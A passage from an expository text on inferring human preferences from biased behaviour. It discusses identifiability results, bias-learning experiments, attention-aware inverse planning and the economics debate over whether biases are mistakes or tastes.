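Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. This should help developers get the most from the system they are training, but it may not reveal what people want. A rater who rightly prefers the inland road for a clumsy car still gives a label that looks like a dislike of speed. If developers reuse the learned reward for a better driver, it will drive too cautiously.

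### People who are still learning

Someone new to a task holds false beliefs that change with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. For example, a viewer might try many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoy each one.

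How much the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by always recommending the learner's last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 unit more than the learner's. For example, if the learner loses 100 units over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. If there are several situations, the observer recommends the learner's last choice in the current one, and the extra loss is at most 1 unit per situation.

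But no method can be sure of recovering the rest of such a person's preferences. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day may find every other genre worthless or may like all genres equally. Either way, the viewer is a no-regret learner and makes the same choices. The observer can safely recommend another thriller, but can't tell what to suggest when there are none left.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they keep choosing worse options some of the time. They choose by the Boltzmann model, using estimates of the rewards that gradually approach the truth. The observer calculates the share of past choices that went to each option and uses the model to infer the rewards from those shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner improves fast enough, the average error in the observer's reward estimates also tends towards zero. The guarantee is weak for options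 that the learner rarely chooses.

Early mistakes distort this method's estimates for a long time. Suppose A is 2 units better than B and β = 1, but for the first 100 choices the person thinks the two are equally good. The observer infers a gap of 0.8 after 200 choices, 1.7 after 1,000 and 1.96 after 10,000. An observer who knew when the person had stopped learning could discard the early choices and get the right answer much sooner.

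The paper leaves open whether a better method could approximate the Boltzmann learner's behaviour with a guarantee that doesn't weaken for rare options. It also lists finding the learner's best option as an open problem, but its proven result implies a weaker guarantee. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the option with the highest estimated reward is at most 0.2 units worse than the best option.

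These guarantees assume that experience corrects the person's mistakes. That is plausible for the optimist on the icy path, who will fall often enough to notice. But a pessimist who always takes the safe route never learns that the short cut is safer than they think, so their behaviour stays the same however long the observer watches.

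## Whether a bias can be learned together with the preferences

Most of the corrections described so far require the observer to know which bias a person has. Evans and colleagues' observer, for example, could conclude that someone discounted hyperbolically only because the researchers had included hyperbolic discounting among its hypotheses. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would be useful to learn a person's biases and preferences together from their behaviour.

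### Why behaviour fits too many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy a planner. It covers everything about how the person decides, including their biases. The observer is looking for a planner g and a reward function R that together produce the person's policy π:

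g(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π exactly, for every situation the person could face, so more data would not remove the difficulty.

Even so, the observer can't exclude any reward function. Whatever R is, there is a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore R and produce π regardless. Take someone who smokes on every coffee break and looks before crossing every road. All of these explanations fit:

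| How the person chooses | Wants to smoke? | Wants to cross safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action, but can't resist cigarettes | No | Yes |
| Always picks the best action | Yes | Yes |
| Always picks the worst action | No | No |
| Picks the worse action, but can't resist cigarettes | Yes | No |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever they want | Doesn't care | Doesn't care |

If the top row is correct, the fourth row is its exact opposite. Whenever g and R fit, the opposite rewards −R also fit when paired with a planner that treats every reward function the way g treats its negative, because the two reversals cancel out.

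An assistant can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Suppose the true rewards are either R or −R, and let J be the total reward under R. If the assistant's policy earns J₀, it loses max J − J₀ when R is right and J₀ − min J when −R is right. The two losses add up to max J − min J, the largest possible loss, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

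Different combinations of biases and preferences can predict the same behavior in every environment, so watching someone in more environments won't necessarily show which combination is right. It can still remove some of the ambiguity in their rewards, such as the kind that potential shaping causes.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone who always picks the worst action sounds contrived, so we might expect this principle to rule such explanations out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes an explanation down, and reason as follows:

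1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. An explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some bad explanations need almost nothing besides the policy. For a person who always picks the best action, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For one who always picks the worst, the 1 becomes −1. For one who follows fixed habits, every reward can be 0. These explanations are about as simple as any that fit.
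3. Reversing the correct explanation takes only two minus signs, so its opposite is about as simple.
4. The correct explanation is probably longer than the bad ones in step 2, because it also has to record which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

Small differences in length matter a great deal because a standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the correct explanation is 50 bits longer than a bad one, the rule makes it about a million billion times less likely.

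Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of someone's anchoring would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't determine what counts as a mistake.

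The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation, but they would need to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the bad explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes the ones in step 2, but it still allows an observer to use one bad explanation in some situations and a different one in the rest.

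### What an observer can add

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree on the answer. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can derive them from observation alone.

Weak assumptions can rule out many explanations. An observer who assumes only that people want to cross roads safely can reject the last three explanations in the table. The first two remain, and they differ on whether the person wants to smoke. The smoker's statement that they wish they could quit would help the observer choose between them, but it is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that people usually mean such things.

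Strong assumptions can also work well in a narrow domain. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route, which improved its recommendations by 16% to 24%. This success is consistent with the theorem, because such methods rely on the assumption that people choose roughly sensibly.

Another kind of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. She calls in either case, but her reasoning is different. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could find out her reasoning by reading her code, provided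 that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually tracked her chance of winning. With a human brain, the observer would first have to find out which activity represents what.

The observer may also know what someone wants in a few tasks. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to infer people's beliefs about a game's controls. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one for someone who maximises expected utility. This fails for people who overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory says many do.

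### Learning the planner with a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well an observer could learn an unknown bias with a few assumptions of this kind. Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward for each square as input and gave the probability of each move as output. Its layers imitated repeated Bellman updates. The researchers could learn a person's biases by holding the rewards fixed and adjusting the network until it reproduced the person's behaviour. They could infer what the person wants by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards instead.

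Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so a single network has to explain all of that person's behaviour. This assumption alone doesn't rule out the possibility that the person always picks the worst action, so each method adds another assumption.

In the known-rewards method, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learned the person's biases from 7,000 such tasks, and the observer then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the near-optimal method, the observer knows none of the person's rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks. They then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks. Because the network started as a good planner, it was unlikely to end up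 as one that always chose the worst action.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. One type planned optimally, and the others were naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic planners, and people who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type had one version with random error and one without. The researchers then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the highest possible true reward the resulting plans earned.

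| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Known-rewards method | Near-optimal method | Exact planner, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Myopic | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive hyperbolic, with random error | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident, with random error | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
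| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the biases beat assuming a fixed Boltzmann model by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. Without the near-optimal start, joint training earned only 2.6%, about what a random reward function would earn, which is consistent with the theorem.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless call the gains small compared with the loss from using a neural network. When the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98%, about ten points more than the network-based methods. The network only approximates good planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers expected better networks to reduce this loss.

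The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because the exact planner's average was well below that of either learning method. The planner also did well for people who were biased but made no random errors, but it did very badly for some of those who made them. It modeled an optimal person, so an exact planner that allowed for each person's random errors might have done much better.

The task also made most biases fairly harmless. As Shah explained to Filan, an observer mainly had to find the square with the highest reward. Even a biased person often ends up there, so the observer can identify that square without understanding the detours. Learning the bias would probably help more in a task with more trade-offs.

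The results also show that a developer who chooses the method that best predicts behaviour can end up with one that infers rewards badly. For the optimal person, the network without the near-optimal start predicted 72% of moves correctly when the walls were rearranged, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted only 26% of moves correctly, partly because several moves are often equally good.

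These results took thousands of tasks per simulated person, and each person had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues accept that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Knowing 7,000 reward functions helped surprisingly little, since the near-optimal method did almost as well on average with none. Shah later told Filan that he expected a helpful AI system to learn what people want mostly in other ways, such as reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them.

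### Learning what a driver overlooks

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take a narrower approach. They assume that the observer knows the person's rewards and the general form of the bias, and needs to find only its strength. The bias concerns attention. A driver can't keep track of everything on the road, so the driver plans with a simplified picture that contains only some of the objects. The probability of planning with picture C is proportional to

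exp(V(C) − n(C) + w₁·n₁(C) + w₂·n₂(C) + …)

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually earn by planning with that picture, and n(C) is the number of objects in it, which stands for mental effort. Each remaining term is the number of objects of one kind, such as ice patches or traffic cones, multiplied by an attention weight. A driver from a warm region might have a negative weight for ice.

Suppose noticing an ice patch would improve a trip by 15 units. With a weight of −10, the log-odds of noticing it are 15 − 1 − 10 = 4, so the driver notices it 98% of the time. With a weight of −20, the log-odds are −6, and the driver almost never notices it.

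Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights, each making 125 trips through a simple grid. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was 100 units, so V(C) usually made drivers notice parked cars whatever weight they had for them. A weight that is hard to estimate for this reason also has little effect on what the driver does.

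They also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver's behavior as odd preferences. The observer knew the true rewards and could adjust the discount factor, the amount of random error, and an added bonus for driving on ice. The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and mostly avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the goal. The poor fit at least made it possible to tell that the model was wrong. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better and hidden the error.

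The method also worked in a realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Twelve minutes of driving were enough to estimate three attention weights. The other cars followed the paths of real vehicles, but the biased driver was a computer program, so the method has not yet been tested on a human driver's attention. The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by taking the rewards as given. Banerjee and colleagues leave the task of inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

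### How exact the correction must be

An estimate of someone's bias will never be perfect, but it may still improve preference inference. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked better than assuming the Boltzmann model, though the paper doesn't claim this for every bias it covers. Its evidence that assuming the wrong type can also help is limited to the two forms of myopia.

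Suppose someone has a present-bias factor of b = 0.75, so that a later benefit of 100 units counts as 75 when they choose. An observer who ignores the bias infers a value of 75. One who assumes b = 0.9 infers 83, and one who assumes b = 0.6 infers 125, which is as far off as ignoring the bias. In this example, any assumed value between 0.6 and 1 gives a more accurate result than ignoring the bias.

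A correction can easily go too far when the bias is weak. For someone with λ = 1.31, the lower of the two averages for loss aversion given earlier, losing $100 feels as bad as winning $131 feels good. An observer who corrects for this with the popular figure of 2.25 concludes that losing $100 is only as bad as missing a gain of $58. An assistant using this estimate would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $60. Its mistakes could cost the person up to $21 per bet on average, compared with $16 if the observer had ignored loss aversion. If the person's λ is 1.955 instead, the same correction reduces the largest average cost from $48 to about $7.

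### Mistake or taste

These calculations treat loss aversion and present bias as mistakes. We can't confirm this from behaviour, because a planner that doubles every loss produces the same choices as a faultless planner whose reward function really does make losses twice as bad.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) summarises a method that the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed for identifying some mistakes. The observer first infers a person's beliefs from their bets, assuming that the person prefers more money to less and a higher chance of winning to a lower one. If those beliefs don't match how often the events really happen, the person has revealed a mistake. The observer then works out what the person would have chosen with correct beliefs.

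This method gives a clear answer for the walker on the icy short cut, whose bets would reveal a believed risk of 5% where the accident record would show 30%. But the method needs a fact to compare the belief with, and no record shows how much a loss ought to hurt.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without asking what people really want underneath. Their cautious standard ranks two options only when the person's choices between them never conflict. It depends on separating the options from the conditions of choice, such as the default, the time of the decision or a number the person has just seen. One test of whether a feature belongs to the option is whether it would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's color passes this test, but "what I chose on the spot" fails because its meaning changes when another person chooses. The resulting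 ranking has no cycles, so any finite list contains at least one option that no other option beats.

A ranking this cautious often leaves options unranked. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. Suppose one person has both valuations and someone offers $5 for their mug. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the mug against the $5. The owner should sell if their reluctance is a mistake and keep the mug if it is a taste.

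The analyst can conclude more from the rule by discarding choices that people made when they were confused or misinformed, but has to justify what to discard. When someone plans one thing and does another, economists disagree about whether to discard the plan or the later choice, and Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

### Whether there is an unbiased preference underneath

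Infante and colleagues object to correcting for biases at all in cases like the mug. They call this correction preference purification, which means working out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning. In their view, it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which the correction is supposed to remove.

Infante and colleagues argue that purified preferences must not depend on context, or they would be no better as a guide than the original choices. They are also supposed to be the person's own judgements, so their consistency can't come from an outside fact. The person must therefore have some way of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences if nothing interfered with it. Infante and colleagues complain that economists who assume people can reason this way don't explain how the reasoning works.

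They illustrate the gap with a man called Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on how prominently each dish is displayed. They imagine a SuperReasoner who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect him. It might, because he could have all these abilities and still not know how much he wants cake.

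This matters for proposals to correct loss aversion by formula. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the loss aversion and the probability weighting, and chooses according to the preferences that remain. This overrules the patient if they really did mind losses more, and if they had no settled view, the doctor is acting on one produced by the formula.

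The objection is weaker where an outside standard exists. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity is making a mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues in reply that purification doesn't need an inner agent if rationality means having preferences that are consistent with one another, rather than reasoning in a particular way. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but consistency alone doesn't select a price for the mug, because a person who stuck to either $3.12 or $7.12 would be consistent.

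If an observer ignores a bias, the harm therefore depends on the answer to this question. The table applies the question to choices from earlier sections.

| What the person does | If it is a mistake | If it is a taste |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, with λ = 2 | Catastrophic, because always refusing is worse than deciding by a coin toss | Harmless, because the inferred rewards are the true ones |
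| Takes 1 unit soon instead of 3 units later, with γ = 0.7 | Catastrophic, because the far reward is better | Right about this choice, but wrong once both rewards are equally far away |
| Takes an icy short cut in the belief that it is safe | Catastrophic | Not a matter of taste, because the real risk is a fact |

Even if loss aversion is a taste, the observer still has to know the person's reference point to predict what they will want next.

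An assistant that doesn't know which answer is right can still act where both agree. On either view, the person with λ = 2 should accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $250, and should refuse if the prize is only $90. For prizes between $100 and $200, where the answers differ, the assistant could ask the person whether they stand by their caution, but the reply may depend on how it asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument for the other side.
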